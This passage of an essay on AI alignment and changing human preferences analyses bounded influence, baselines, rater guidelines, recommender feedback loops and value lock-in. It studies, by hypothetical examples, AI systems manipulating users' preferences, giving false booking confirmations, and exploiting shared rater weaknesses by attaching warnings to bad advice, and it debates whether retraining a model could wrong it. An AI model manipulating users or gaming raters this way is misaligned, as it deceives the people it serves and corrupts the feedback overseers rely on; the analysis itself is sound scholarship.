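A penalty of 15 is just enough for ten weeks, but a hundred weeks would require 195. Over a long enough period, the gain outweighs any fixed penalty, so a firm limit would protect her better.

People's wishes about their own future wants can also conflict. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget the instruction and order a burger. Elster would recognise the first request as precommitment, but that doesn't settle whether she may cancel it. And if the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, it may have partly caused her new request.

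*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits in place of penalties. A system may try to improve a person's well-being only within five constraints:

1. *Inner coherence*: it doesn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals, identity and values.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, the person doesn't regret what happened.
3. *Bounded influence*: it doesn't shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
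4. *Epistemic integrity*: it doesn't increase factual errors that affect what they want.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what they want, the more it keeps their options open.

Epistemic integrity would rule out the false booking confirmations, and empowerment would give the app a reason to keep the varied feed available to Leila. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as any test of later approval, because Leila would be delighted with the narrow feed when judging it by the values she ends up with.

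Bounded influence is better suited to her case. If we measure the change by how much she values the narrow feed, it comes to 2.5 in each of the last eight weeks, or 20 in total. A limit of 10 would rule out the feed. It would also rule out the violin lessons if the baseline were no lessons. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education one might instead compare the system with a human tutor. If a tutor would have changed Leila's taste as much, the system's influence would count as zero. Which changes are acceptable therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline.

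A baseline of no intervention would be bad for Maya, who lost interest in courses while the college was closed to her. Under that baseline, her low expectations would count as natural and any attempt to raise them would count as influence. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that such a baseline is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

Another weakness of the formula for bounded influence is that it compares *average* preferences under the system with those under the baseline. If an app tossed a coin to decide whether to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right, the average might not move. Measuring how far each possible path departs from the baseline would fix this. The system would still have to infer people's preferences from what they say and do, and nobody has yet shown that it could do so accurately enough to enforce the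 limits.

### Preferences that earlier training helped form

A new system may learn wants that somebody else shaped. Developers often give paid raters written guidelines. If the guidelines favour answers that recommend seeing a doctor, and 95% of ratings then do so, this shows that the raters have learned the guidelines, not that patients want the advice. Training raters can be reasonable, since untrained ones may reward a confident answer that is wrong. But developers can't cite the resulting agreement as evidence that their guidelines were right. They could ask some randomly chosen raters to judge the same answers without the guidelines. This would show how much the guidelines changed the ratings, but not which group had better judgement.

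Paid raters offer one protection. Williams and colleagues observe that a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. But guidelines can create a shared weakness. If every rater has learned to reward a warning about risks, a model may learn to attach the warning to bad advice.

Later recommender systems learn from records that earlier ones shaped. Suppose a music app has played a woman 950 country songs and 50 jazz songs, and she finished 475 of the country songs and 30 of the jazz songs. A new system that counted finished songs would rank country far above jazz for her. But she finished 60% of the jazz and only 50% of the country, so she may like jazz slightly more. Dividing by the number of songs played in each genre corrects for the old system's choices, but it can't show whether years of country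 music have also changed her taste.

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, worries that records of behaviour leave out people's desires about which desires to act on, and argues that relying on these records frustrates those desires. In a simplified formula for ranking social media posts, the predicted chance that a user will comment counts three times as much as the chance of a like, and the chance of a share counts ten times as much as a like. Someone who wishes she could stop arguing with strangers may still comment every night, and each comment will lead the system to show her more arguments.

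Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. A lawyer who keeps seeing videos about painting might wonder whether she chose the right career. But if she doesn't know why the videos appeared, she could mistake a taste the app encouraged for a discovery about who she has always been. Brown therefore favours recommenders that explain their choices and let users control them. For Leila, an explanation might reveal a covert influence, though she could still enjoy the quarrels after reading it.

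Text written with AI creates a longer chain of influence. For example, 50% of people might favour a policy, while 80% of a chatbot's text favours it. If half of all new text comes from people and half from the chatbot, 65% of the text will favour the policy. A new chatbot trained to reproduce that text will then favour the policy 65% of the time. As long as people's views stay at 50%, the slant will shrink with each later chatbot.

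The result is different if people are influenced by what they read. Suppose that in each round, public support moves a fifth of the way towards the share of text in favour. Support rises from 50% to 53%, then to 54.2%, and eventually settles at 55%, where the chatbots settle too. A researcher would then find that chatbots and people agreed perfectly, and might conclude that the chatbots had learned human values. Labelling AI-written text would help prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't reveal what people would have thought if they had never read that text.

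Refusing to learn from anything recent would create the opposite problem, *value lock-in*, in which AI systems hold a society to values it has outgrown. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded in building AI, and that everyone still used a version with their values. Freedman proposes a cheaper way to keep systems up to date. Developers first learn a small set of basic patterns, V, that explain how people's preferences differ. They represent each person n by a set of weights on those patterns:

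Rₙ = wₙV.

A jury of these models then votes on which answer an AI system should give. When values change, developers ask new people some of the old questions and fit only the new weights.

Freedman tested the method with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. It works both forward and backward in time, so it could also update a modern jury to sixteenth-century values. It would follow a shift in public opinion from 50% to 55% whatever the reason for the change. This helps avoid lock-in, but developers who worry about manipulation would need to investigate why opinion had changed before asking the new jury to vote.

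### When a model endorses its own values

AI models can express approval of the values that training gave them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It states that it plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and it lists several Claude models among its contributors. If a model trained on the document says it agrees with the values described there, its agreement is weak evidence that they are good, because training on a worse document might have produced agreement too. Disagreement could be more informative, at least if developers had not trained the model to disagree.

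Philosophers have debated whether it would be wrong to design an AI that had interests of its own and served people willingly. Steve Petersen has defended designing artificial servants who want to serve. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with the moral standing of a human being should have proper self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers gave it. The dispute resembles the one about the Deferential Wife, whose wholehearted wish to serve her husband meets Frankfurt's standard but not the standard of those who require self-respect. Enoch's account is harder to apply because it depends on whether someone's wants arose from a wrong done to them. A child has rights before her upbringing shapes what she wants, but it is unclear whether a model has any before its first training. If it later developed interests, retraining it to be more obedient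 could wrong it in a way that the first training did not.
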